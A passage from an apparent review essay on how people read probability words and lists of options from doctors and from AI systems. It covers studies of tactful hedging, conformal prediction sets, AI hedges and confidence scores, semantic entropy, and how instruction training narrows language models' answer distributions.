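Speakers also choose words to spare people's feelings, and listeners know this. Bonnefon and Villejoubert used this in *Tactful or Doubtful?* to explain why people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes something worse. They asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, at around 4%. For each condition, participants rated how well ten percentages, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor thought, then said whether the doctor had used "possibly" out of uncertainty or tact.

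Only 17% thought the doctor was being tactful about insomnia, but 60% thought so about deafness. The table gives the average percentage that participants rated as the best match.

| Condition | Those who thought the doctor was unsure | Those who thought the doctor was tactful | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 57% | 71% | 59% |
| Deafness | 55% | 74% | 67% |

Within each of the first two columns, the condition makes little difference. Deafness has a higher overall average mainly because more people thought the doctor was being tactful about it. If 60% had thought the doctor was being tactful about insomnia, its average would have been about 65%. The 295 people who thought the doctor was simply unsure in both cases gave almost identical figures for the two conditions, 57% and 56%.

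The participants answered the question about tact last, so some may have used it to justify a high figure they had already given. But speakers do behave roughly as these listeners assumed. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, asked 132 Americans to tell a friend about a 50% chance that a newly bought second-hand car would break down, and about a 50% chance that the friend's shares would lose value. The speakers chose from seven phrases between "a very small probability" and "quite probable", and gave their reason. In about 42% of cases, the reason was to be tactful or to protect themselves in case they were wrong.

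In the car scenario, 51% of the tactful speakers chose a phrase that understated the risk, compared with 14% of those who only wanted to inform. Among speakers who were protecting themselves, 42% understated the risk and 42% overstated it. A speaker has reason to understate a danger if they fear blame for a false alarm, and to overstate it if they fear blame for missing a real one. So a listener who correctly guesses that the speaker is protecting themselves doesn't know whether to adjust the probability up or down.

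### Rare but dangerous options

Severity can also affect whether an option is on the list at all. A doctor who sees a patient with a sudden headache may mention bleeding in the brain while thinking it very unlikely, because missing it could be fatal. The naming rules considered so far depend only on probability. A rule that takes danger into account might be to name an option if

probability × harm from overlooking it > threshold

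Suppose overlooking an ordinary cause of headache does 1 unit of harm and overlooking a bleed does 100. If the doctor names a cause only when its probability multiplied by this harm is above 0.15, an ordinary cause must have a probability above 15%, but a bleed needs only more than 0.15%. Both may appear in the same sentence, joined by "or". A patient who divides the probability equally among three named causes would give the bleed 33%.

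What the patient should infer depends on the doctor's rule for mentioning options. Suppose the doctor puts a bleed at 1% for nine in ten patients with these symptoms and at 20% for the tenth. If the doctor names only options above 15%, a patient who hears about a bleed can conclude that the doctor puts it at 20%. A doctor who follows the danger rule would mention it to all ten, so the patient can't tell from the mention whether the doctor's estimate is 1% or 20%, and should settle on the average, 2.9%.

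A patient who initially considers the two rules equally likely should estimate the probability of a bleed at about 4.5%, close to the lower figure. A doctor following the danger rule mentions a bleed ten times as often, so once the patient hears a bleed mentioned, that rule is ten times as likely as the other. The more obviously dangerous an option is, the less a patient can infer about its probability from the fact that the doctor mentioned it.

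Omitting a dangerous option is more informative under this rule. If the doctor doesn't mention a bleed, a patient who knows the danger rule can infer that the doctor puts its probability below 0.15%. Under the 15% rule, the doctor could think there was a 14% chance of a bleed and still not mention it.

The extra brain scans that medical students recommended in the experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues don't show whether patients reason this way. A doctor names a dangerous condition partly so that someone will check for it, and a scan is a sensible response to even a small chance of something fatal. To find out whether naming a condition makes it seem more likely, researchers would have to ask participants for probabilities as well as recommendations.

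Side effects raise the same difficulty, because a leaflet may list an effect because it is serious or simply for completeness. The words that describe the risk can also mislead. Teigen cites a medical risk scale, recommended by a health authority in 1996, on which any risk above 1% was "high". Students and even doctors took "high risk" to mean about 40% to 50%, and "low risk" to mean 5% to 10%, which is high on that scale. In another study, people rated complications that affected 2 patients in 1,000 as worse when they were described as high risk than when they were described as low risk, although people could see the number.

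A patient who notices that one of the named diagnoses is much worse than the others could reasonably interpret this in two ways. The doctor may be being tactful, in which case the diagnosis is probably more likely than the wording suggests, or may have named it as a precaution, in which case it is probably less likely than its place on the list suggests. Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked about one condition at a time, so their results don't show which interpretation patients would favor when a serious diagnosis is listed with milder ones. A doctor can prevent the confusion by explaining why the diagnosis is on the list, for example by saying that a bleed is very unlikely but that a scan will rule it out.

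## How people read several options from an AI system

When a mechanic says the problem could be the battery, the starter motor or the fuel pump, the car owner's inferences depend on believing that the mechanic knows about cars and is trying to help. The owner may not believe either of these things about a chatbot that gives the same list. An owner who thinks chatbots just list parts that people often mention together has little reason to infer anything from the choice of those three, while one who thinks the chatbot is well informed and trying to help can interpret the list much as they would the mechanic's.

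Few experiments with users of AI systems test which view people take, and they measure several different things. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour, which are roughly whether an AI deserves trust, whether people trust it, and whether they act on what it tells them. For option lists, we also need to know how confident people think the AI is in each option. This may differ from how confident they are in that option themselves, as it did for the owner who had just fitted a new battery.

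### How confident people think an AI is

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, asked people how confident an AI seemed. In their first experiment, 113 people tried to spot which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched "another person" and "a robot" do the same task, and after each choice they rated how confident the person or robot had seemed, from 0 to 100. Both performances came from the same statistical rules, based on an earlier human participant's record, so the robot was no faster or more accurate than the person. People still rated the robot as more confident.

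The table shows the average ratings in this experiment and four later ones.

| What the other did | People | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted a pattern, at human speed | 113 | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Spotted a pattern, quickly and regularly | 109 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| The same, with "a computer algorithm" instead of a robot | 56 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Said which of two countries had more (or fewer) people | 59 | 63.2 | 59.1 |
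| Named the emotion on a face | 60 | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The question about countries is the most similar to what people ask a chatbot, and its gap was only about four points. For emotions there was no overall difference. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute confidence to machines on tasks they expect machines to do well, and tested this with 57 people who watched two algorithms. At first one algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Then both were right equally often, but people still rated the first as slightly more confident (58.9 against 55.1).

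In another experiment, 52 people could change their answer after receiving advice, and they did so more often when the advice came from an algorithm. Unlike the ratings, this result measures people's choices rather than their beliefs about the agent's confidence.

These results bear on the competence assumption, which people must make before they can conclude that an AI has ruled out the options it doesn't list. But the agents in these experiments made choices without speaking, so the results don't show whether people expect an AI to share what it knows. The results also concern single answers. A list of three might surprise people who expect an AI to be confident, and lead them to conclude that the case is unusually hard.

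How much an expectation of confidence should affect the owner's estimate depends on the naming rule. The earlier example treated three belief states as equally likely. An owner who expects AI systems to be confident might instead give a probability of 50% to the first state, which puts the battery at 92%, and 25% to each of the others. If the speaker always names three causes, this raises the owner's estimate for the battery from 62.7% to 70%. Under the 15% rule, the estimate stays the same because the owner can already tell the state from the length of the list.

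People also respond to confidence differently depending on what the AI tells them. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that participants accepted an AI's recommendations more often when it expressed high confidence, even when it was wrong, and rejected good advice when it expressed less confidence than its accuracy warranted. Monaro (2026), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found the opposite effect in lie detection. People departed more from a model's predictions when it was more confident, especially when it predicted that someone was lying. This was partly because participants overestimated how well humans detect lies, and the social consequences of calling someone a liar may also have contributed. Both studies measured people's choices, and together they show why choices are a poor guide to what people think the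 AI believes, because someone who rejects its answer may still have understood its confidence correctly.

### Choosing from a prediction set

The largest experiments in which people receive several options from an AI use prediction sets, which are lists of candidate answers produced by a statistical procedure. The procedure is often designed so that the list contains the right answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage. The experiments below use conformal prediction, which usually gives a short list when the model is confident and a long one when it isn't.

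Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether this variation in length is useful. They gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object in an oddly angled photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. On each task, a third of the people had no help, a third always saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw a set of its answers that varied in size. Both kinds of list included the correct answer about equally often, between 92% and 98% of the time depending on the task, and people saw this figure alongside the list.

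On all three tasks, people were more accurate with the sets that varied in size than with the fixed lists of three, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with the varying sets and 55.4% with the fixed lists. They would have done better by always accepting the model's first choice, which was right 67.2% of the time.

This could mean that people read a short list as a sign of confidence. However, the varying sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels, and that alone would improve accuracy. Someone who picks at random from a list containing the right answer will be right a third of the time if the list has three items and every time if it has one. Cresswell and colleagues credit both the shorter sets and the information about uncertainty, but their comparison can't separate the two. In a follow-up with slightly longer emotion sets,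 accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of the same size, but fewer sets had just one label.

People may have noticed more than the number of labels they could choose from. Those given sets of varying size picked an answer from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, almost exactly matching its stated coverage. Those given fixed-size lists did so 97%, 94% and 99% of the time. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that variation in size helps people judge when to trust a list, though the differences are small and they didn't test them statistically. They measured only people's choices. They also deliberately withheld the model's ranking of the labels, so the results can't show how people interpret order.

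In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 images each, with 1,000 possible labels. One group saw no predictions. The second saw the model's top prediction with its probability, and the third saw the top ten with their probabilities. The last group saw a prediction set, ordered from most to least likely but without probabilities. Four of each person's images were ordinary, and the other twelve were badly distorted by blur, frost or snow.

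Overall accuracy was 41% without predictions, 63% with one, 64% with ten and 66% with a set. The results differed greatly between kinds of image, as the table shows.

| Images | One prediction | Ten predictions | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and hard (8 labels per set on average) | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted but easy | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted and hard (30 labels per set) | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
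| Distorted and very uncertain (91 labels per set) | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The sets helped most where the model's first choice was often wrong, although in the last row people who saw no predictions did just as well, at 52.2%. On ordinary hard images, where each set had about 52 labels, accuracy with a set dropped to 52.8%. Zhang and colleagues think people struggle to work through so many labels.

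The second row is the most relevant to option lists. The model's first choice was right for every one of those images, and every set contained the right label, yet people did about ten points worse with a set than with a single answer. Length can't fully explain this, because the pattern was similar whether the sets averaged 5 labels or 28, and people who saw ten predictions with probabilities still did better than those who saw a set. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the probabilities helped people find the right label. If so, naming several options without showing that one is a clear favourite makes people measurably less accurate.

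At the end of the study, participants could describe how they had made their choices. In the prediction-set group, 26 people said they trusted the AI's predictions, and 13 of them said they concentrated on the top suggestions. This is a small number, but it is direct evidence that some users treat the order of an AI's options as a ranking.

People also tended to choose from the list. For the four ordinary images, 90% of those who saw a set and 95% of those who saw ten predictions gave only answers the AI had listed, compared with 39% of those who saw one prediction. For the twelve distorted images, the shares were 48%, 25% and 3% respectively, partly because twelve images give more opportunities to choose something else. Users may choose from a list just because they have no better idea, without believing that nothing else is possible. But the practical effect is the same as that of an exhaustivity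 inference, because the user never acts on an option the AI left out.

Besides choice, Zhang and colleagues measured how much participants would pay to have the same predictions in another round. Participants offered an average of $1.78 for sets, $1.84 for ten predictions and $1.70 for one. Compared with no predictions, each display had raised their earnings by only about 90 cents, and sets had raised them most, by 98 cents. Participants evidently didn't notice that the sets had been slightly more useful.

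### Strategies for reading a set

A prediction set lists candidates without indicating which are more credible, so readers have to judge that themselves. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways readers might do this. The paper is theoretical but draws on reports from participants in experiments like Zhang's.

Suppose the AI gives a set containing the battery, the starter motor and the fuel pump, with a stated coverage of 90%. Before seeing the set, the owner thought there was a 45% chance that the battery was at fault, 15% for each of the other two parts, and 25% for everything else. The table shows what three readers would conclude. The third reader is a garage that has kept records of every car for which the AI gave this same set, and its figures are invented for the example.

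| Reader | Battery | Starter motor | Fuel pump | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the probability equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Combines the set with prior beliefs | 54% | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| Has records of identical sets | 70% | 12% | 8% | 10% |

The first reader gives each of the k listed options a probability of 1/k and everything else zero. Hullman and colleagues call this suppressing uncertainty, because the reader treats a 90% chance that the set contains the answer as a certainty. This reader splits probability equally among the options, as in partition dependence, and assumes the list is complete, which is a full exhaustivity inference.

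The second reader uses the set to check existing beliefs. This reader gives the listed options 90% in total, splits it in the ratio of the owner's earlier probabilities (45 to 15 to 15), and leaves 10% for everything else. Coverage is an average over many sets, but this method treats the 90% as a fact about this particular one. The procedure might include the right answer 98% of the time for simple faults and only 70% for strange ones, and the owner can't tell from the coverage figure which kind this is.

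The garage avoids that mistake because it has records of how often each part was at fault when this exact set appeared. No one could get better probabilities from the set alone, but few users have such records. A mechanic who had examined the car and knew exactly how its symptoms related to faults would learn nothing from the set.

Readers may also consider unlisted options that resemble the listed ones. An owner who sees "battery" may start to wonder about the battery cable. In a possible sign of this, Zhang and colleagues found that on the hardest distorted images, people's answers were slightly closer in meaning to the correct label when the set was longer, though no more likely to be exactly right. Other readers use a list mainly to save effort. They look into the named options first and choose between them based on what they find.

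A cautious reader may choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, without estimating probabilities. Suppose buying a battery immediately wastes $120 if something else is at fault, and a test to find the fault costs $40 whatever the cause. The cautious owner pays for the test, because losing $40 is better than losing $120. If the balanced model's probabilities are correct, the test is also cheaper on average, since buying a battery would waste about $77 (64% of $120). If the lopsided model's probabilities are correct, the owner has spent $40 to avoid an average loss of less than $10.

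Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this cautious rule is best for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants protection against bad outcomes. They argue that no single rule is best for someone who wants to do well on average, because the set doesn't contain enough information. Two sensible people can therefore read the same set differently without either making an error.

We can't tell which strategies people use from the experiments on prediction sets, because they recorded which label each person picked, and different strategies often lead to the same pick. For example, the owner who combines the set with prior beliefs and the garage would both test the battery first, though one thinks it 54% likely to be at fault and the other 70%. Hullman and colleagues recommend comparing people's performance with what each strategy predicts. Asking people for their probabilities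 would be simpler, but the experiments on verbal probability showed that the answers may depend on how the question is asked.

### Several answers instead of one list

A user can also see several possibilities by asking a model the same question more than once. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond when the answers disagree. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany, with similar supporting details. The researchers had edited the passages and chosen the combinations, so the mix didn't reflect how often the model would give each answer.

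Disagreement between passages lowered people's ratings of the AI's capacity, a measure of trust. One participant complained, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer." Others thought the reasoning in the passages was sound even though the conclusions differed. Participants also had different ideas of what the AI was. Some described an assistant that could "get confused", and others described a program with a database behind it. People who picture an assistant are more likely to interpret a change of answer as uncertainty, while those who picture a database program may interpret it as a malfunction.

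People whose first answer differed from the AI's were also less likely to switch to its answer when its passages disagreed, though most still did. After reading one passage, or several that agreed, 54 of 57 switched. When two of three passages agreed and the third did not, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer. One explained their confidence by pointing out that "Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

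Counting answers like this roughly estimates a model's answer distribution and can be more informative than a list. If the owner asks for a single cause in three fresh conversations, all three answers will be "the battery" about 78% of the time with the lopsided model and about 5% of the time with the balanced one. If the owner started with even odds on the two models, three "battery" answers should make them about 94% sure that the model is lopsided. The original list of three causes fits both models equally well, so it would leave the odds even.

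After adjusting for how many of the passages were correct, Lee and colleagues also found that people who read two passages answered questions about them better when the passages disagreed. People who read three showed no such benefit, and the unadjusted scores were about the same for consistent and inconsistent passages. Participants' comments suggest that the disagreement made them read more carefully.

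Order also mattered. People did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse on the main question when the first passage was wrong. They may have taken the first passage as the AI's preferred answer, or just read it more attentively. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying only the order of an AI's answers, but it used whole passages rather than a few words joined by "or". None of the experiments varied only which options a chatbot named and then asked readers how likely each one was. None measured the decoded distribution, which would show whether an owner took "the battery, the starter motor or the fuel pump" as an even three-way split.

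### Hedges and confidence scores

A reply can also state its uncertainty in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right for four of the eight. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

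| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge made people less confident in the AI's answers and less inclined to follow them. The impersonal hedge has almost the same literal meaning, but its effects were weaker, and none was clearly different from having no hedge.

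Kim and colleagues measured trust, choice, and people's own confidence that the AI's answer was right. None of these is quite the same as how confident people thought the AI was. Steyvers and colleagues, who compared models' confidence with readers', also asked how confident people were in the answer. In both studies, a low confidence rating could mean that the reader thought the AI was unsure or thought it was sure but wrong.

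Accuracy improved even though the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers and checked more. In the first-person group, they reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. But any doubt looks useful when an AI is wrong half the time. People with no AI did slightly better than every other group. With a system that was usually right, hedges placed at random might do more harm than good.

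One participant in the first-person group found the AI "very non-committal in its answers" and therefore hard to trust, treating the hedge as a failure to help. Readers could react the same way to a list of options. An owner who thinks the model knows more than it is saying may conclude that it is avoiding commitment rather than that the three causes are about equally likely.

Giving each part of an answer its own uncertainty score should reduce this ambiguity. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty to 192 people, who answered similar medical questions. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and the points for and against it, each with its own score. A third saw individual words shaded, with darker shading for words the model had been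 less certain about. The last group saw the answer with no scores.

More detail did not make people more careful. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those without scores (73% against 67%). The diagram did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but it made them check its answers less. People who saw it clicked on a linked source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those without scores, and made fewer web searches. They were also less confident in their own final answers. None of the displays improved accuracy or changed how confident people were in the AI's answers.

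These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the level of detail. The scores for whole answers and for separate claims came from prompting the model for them, while the shading came from the probabilities it computed for each word. The three displays also looked quite different. Villavicencio and colleagues chose these differences deliberately, because real systems differ in the same ways, but the diagram itself may have discouraged checking by making the answer look complete.

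A list with a percentage beside each option would resemble the diagram more than the other displays do. An owner who reads "battery, 92%" doesn't have to guess how confident the model is. They may also be less inclined to take ten minutes to test the battery with a voltmeter, and skipping the test is reasonable only if the model is right about as often as the percentage implies.

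## What it means for a model to have a distribution over answers

A researcher can get a figure such as "battery, 92%" in several ways. So far, the car example has used each model's answer distribution, which comes from asking the same question many times. A researcher could also ask the model directly for its probabilities, or calculate the probability the model assigns to a sentence naming each cause. For one model and one car, these methods might give results as different as the invented ones below.

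| Method | Battery | Starter motor | Fuel pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a single cause many times and count | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Ask for the probability of each cause | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Score a sentence naming each cause | 38% | 33% | 29% |

An owner who saw the first row would go and find jump leads, while one who saw the last would test all three parts.

### Ten answers to one question

At each step of a reply, the software draws the next piece of text at random, using the probabilities the model has computed. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them to total 100%, so temperature 1 leaves them unchanged. Suppose one word decides which cause the lopsided model names. Its probabilities of 92%, 5% and 3% become 71%, 16% and 13% at temperature 2, and 99.6%, 0.3% and 0.1%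 at temperature 0.5. An answer distribution is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

Suppose the owner asks a model for a single cause ten times at temperature 1 and gets ten differently worded answers.

| Cause | Answers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Flat battery | "The battery is flat", "It's a dead battery", "Your battery has run down", "A flat battery", "Dead battery", "The battery has no charge" | 6 |
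| Starter motor | "The starter motor has failed", "A faulty starter motor" | 2 |
| Battery terminals | "Corroded battery terminals" | 1 |
| Fuel pump | "The fuel pump has failed" | 1 |

Grouping answers by meaning requires a rule for when two answers mean the same thing. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. They used a small language model to judge this, and its judgements matched their own labels about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another. Other methods, such as the one in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), convert answers to lists of numbers and group the answers whose lists are close together.

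Entropy then summarises how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

H = − Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c. Kuhn and colleagues calculate it by adding the model's probabilities for the answers in the group. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a simpler version that uses the group's share of the sample, so it also works for chatbots whose probabilities aren't available. With this version, the ten answers have an entropy of 1.09. Without grouping, the entropy would be 2.30, as if all ten answers had different meanings. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy, which is 3.0 with grouping and 10 without.

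The result depends on how finely the rule divides the answers. An owner who counts corroded terminals as battery trouble has three groups instead of four, and the entropy drops to 0.80. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the division was too fine. A model asked when a television service was launched sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly classed the model as uncertain.

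Entropy also doesn't show whether one answer is a clear favourite. The balanced model (36%, 34%, 30%) has an entropy of 1.10, almost the same as the ten answers above, although six of those ten agree. Ten answers are a small sample, and about 43% of the time the lopsided model would name the battery in all ten and never mention its other two causes.

Even so, the measure helps spot mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from models in the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now old, and tested how well entropy separated wrong answers from right ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, entropy over meanings averaged 0.79 and entropy over exact wordings averaged 0.69.

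### Giving one answer and describing them all

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compares the answers a model gives with the probabilities it states. The researchers told GPT-4o which distribution its answers should follow, then asked for a single answer 200 times at temperature 1.

| Distribution they asked for | Distribution of the 200 answers |
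|---|---|
| 70%, 30% | 100%, 0% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 98%, 2%, 1% |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% |

The model responded to the instruction. When Jang and colleagues swapped the first pair of percentages, all 200 answers switched to the other option. But the model treated the instruction as if it had one right answer. Raising the temperature could not have fixed this. For the 70/30 target, the model made its first choice about 2.5 million times as probable as its second. Matching that target would take a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

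The same model matched the target distribution much more closely when it could describe the whole distribution in one reply, either by stating probabilities or by writing out 20 answers. Over five tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.03 for both kinds of description and 0.52 for single answers. Seven other prompts for single answers, including one that warned the model about its bias, gave distances of 0.43 to 0.52.

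Copying percentages from a prompt is easy, so it is more informative to test a model without giving it the percentages. Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, using 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. In one condition, the model answered each question as 100 different people, using details such as age, sex and party given in the prompt. In the other, it estimated the percentages directly. The average distance from the real results was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the direct estimates. Jang and colleagues also took 100 pairs of a question and a simulated person and ran each pair 50 times. For 57 of the pairs, the model gave the same answer every time.

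The study found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2, though it was weaker in some. Single answers missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests, while lists of 20 never missed by more than 0.05. Newer models may differ. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of its replies, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common number in only 11%.

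Jang and colleagues call this a gap between what a model knows and what it does. In the car example, though, always giving the same answer needn't be a fault. An owner who asks for a single cause wants the most likely one, not a random draw, so a good mechanic would also say "the battery" every time. The mechanic could still add that only about half of such cars have a flat battery. The survey results suggest that a model may be able to give such a figure even when its repeated answers don't reflect it.

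The lists of 20 worked because they could repeat an answer. Lists with one entry were as bad as ordinary single answers, and lists with five were much better. The longer lists were also in nearly the same order each time, so the model was apparently laying out proportions rather than making 20 separate draws. An option list names each cause only once, so it can't show proportions this way.

### Scoring the words

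The remaining method does not ask the model a question at all. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, took about 89,000 multiple-choice questions from ten collections and turned every option into a statement. They then calculated each statement's perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N pieces,

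perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(piece, given the pieces before it))

Bondielli and colleagues counted the statement with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice, then compared this choice with the model's answer to the original question. They tested 95 models with 0.1 billion to 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and left out models that reason before answering.

Small models often did better when scored on statements than when they answered the question. As models grew, the accuracy of their answers rose steeply and overtook that of the statement scores, which improved only slowly. Training models to follow instructions made this happen at smaller sizes but hardly changed the statement scores. When Bondielli and colleagues instead scored the options as answers to the question, with all of them in view, accuracy changed with model size much as it did for ordinary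 answering. So "the likelihood the model assigns to an answer" can mean either the score of a statement or the score of an option as a reply to the question, and the two can give quite different results.

In most of the models, the perplexities of the first and second choices were nearly equal. The models may still have had a clear preference, because perplexity averages over every token in the sentence. If one ten-token statement is 2.3 times as probable as another, as with 70% against 30%, their perplexities differ by only about 9%.

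An answer's score also depends on how many ways there are to phrase it. Suppose a model gives "flat battery" a probability of 25%, "dead battery" 20%, "run-down battery" 15%, "starter motor" 30% and "fuel pump" 10%. The three battery phrases total 60%, but a researcher who scores only one phrase per cause will rank the starter motor first. Bondielli and colleagues kept the wording of their statements closely matched to limit such effects, and they acknowledge that some may remain.

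### How later training narrows the distribution

A chatbot's initial training on text and its later training to follow instructions favour different distributions.

In the initial stage of training, the penalty for each piece of text is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. Suppose that in otherwise identical texts, the cause is the battery 60% of the time, the starter motor 25% and the fuel pump 15%. A model that uses exactly these probabilities has an average penalty of 0.94. One that puts 98% on the battery and 1% on each of the others has an average penalty of 1.85, so training pushes it towards the true proportions.

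Later training often rewards a single good answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a model that names causes in proportion to their probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% earns 0.445 points on average (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²). A model that always says "the battery" earns 0.6. The reward therefore favours always giving the most likely answer, even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

Jang and colleagues measured this narrowing by comparing models before and after instruction training. The table shows the average distance from five target distributions when the models gave one answer at a time.

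| Model | After initial training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

For another model, OLMo-2, the developers have released a version from every stage of training. The distance rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after training on example answers, to 0.41 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 0.44 after training with rewards for correct answers. Rewards can't be the whole explanation, since the distance had already grown before that last stage. More training doesn't always increase the distance, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained on much more text prediction, mainly on computer code, did slightly better than the original.

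The models in the table received different prompts before and after instruction training, which could explain some of the difference. Jang and colleagues therefore also kept the prompt fixed while gradually adding to Qwen2.5 the changes made by instruction training. The average probability of its most likely answer rose from 59% with none of the changes to 85% with all of them.

A narrow distribution may thus reflect how developers trained the model more than how strong the evidence is. The earlier suggestion of asking in three fresh conversations has the same weakness. If all three replies are "the battery", the model probably gives that answer nearly every time, but the battery may be at fault less often than that. A model may also have learned a common misconception and repeat it every time. Farquhar and colleagues note that their method can't catch such errors. It catches arbitrary ones,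 as when a model asked about the cancer drug sotorasib names the right target on some attempts and a similar wrong one on others.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that models were well calibrated before instruction training and overconfident after it. They attribute the good calibration to the initial training, which should correct miscalibration when the fix is easy. If a model had 70% confidence in a class of answers but was right only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce its penalty. But to make that change, the model must in effect predict its answer before it starts to write. That is harder if it works through the problem step by step first, and they found that calibration then broke down even in models without instruction training. Many current chatbots have had instruction training and also reason before they answer, so there is little reason to expect their answer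 distributions to be calibrated.

### Predicting its own answers

A model's own report of how it tends to answer may also mislead. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer, and compared each prediction with what the model actually did. A score of 0 means the model did no better than a simple rule, such as always predicting the most common outcome, and the maximum is 1. The best average score, from DeepSeek-V3.1, was 0.147.

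In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly calculated the combined weight of two people as 623 pounds. Zeng and colleagues then added a remark that gave one person's weight as a pound less than the problem implied. Both models predicted that they would ignore the remark, but GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini did so in all ten. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 put the probability that its code would use certain built-in functions at 92%, but only one of its five attempts used them.

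The most relevant test for option lists used multiple-choice questions and seven models whose internal probabilities Zeng and colleagues could read. They asked each model which option was its second choice and how far apart the probabilities of its first and second choices were. Including this test lowered all seven models' overall scores. Because the overall score is a plain average of the test scores, the drops imply that the models scored between about −0.02 and −0.33 on this test, worse than if they had given the same answer every time. An owner who reads "the battery, the starter motor or the fuel pump" can't tell how much more likely the top candidate is than the next, and these models could not reliably report that gap.

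Zeng and colleagues improved the average score of three models by training them on such questions. But a model trained to predict its own behaviour did not consistently beat a different model trained to predict the same behaviour. Successful predictions may therefore come from general knowledge of how language models behave, without any access to the model's own internal states.

These results don't contradict the accurate descriptions in the survey experiment, because estimating what share of Americans hold an opinion takes knowledge of Americans, while a model needs knowledge of itself to estimate how often its next answer will be "the battery".

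### Is any of this a belief?

One can object that an answer distribution is not a belief. A mechanic who thinks there is a 60% chance that the battery is at fault will say "the battery" every time a customer asks for the most likely cause, even though the mechanic isn't certain. Changing a model's temperature also changes how often it gives each answer, but not what it has learned about cars.

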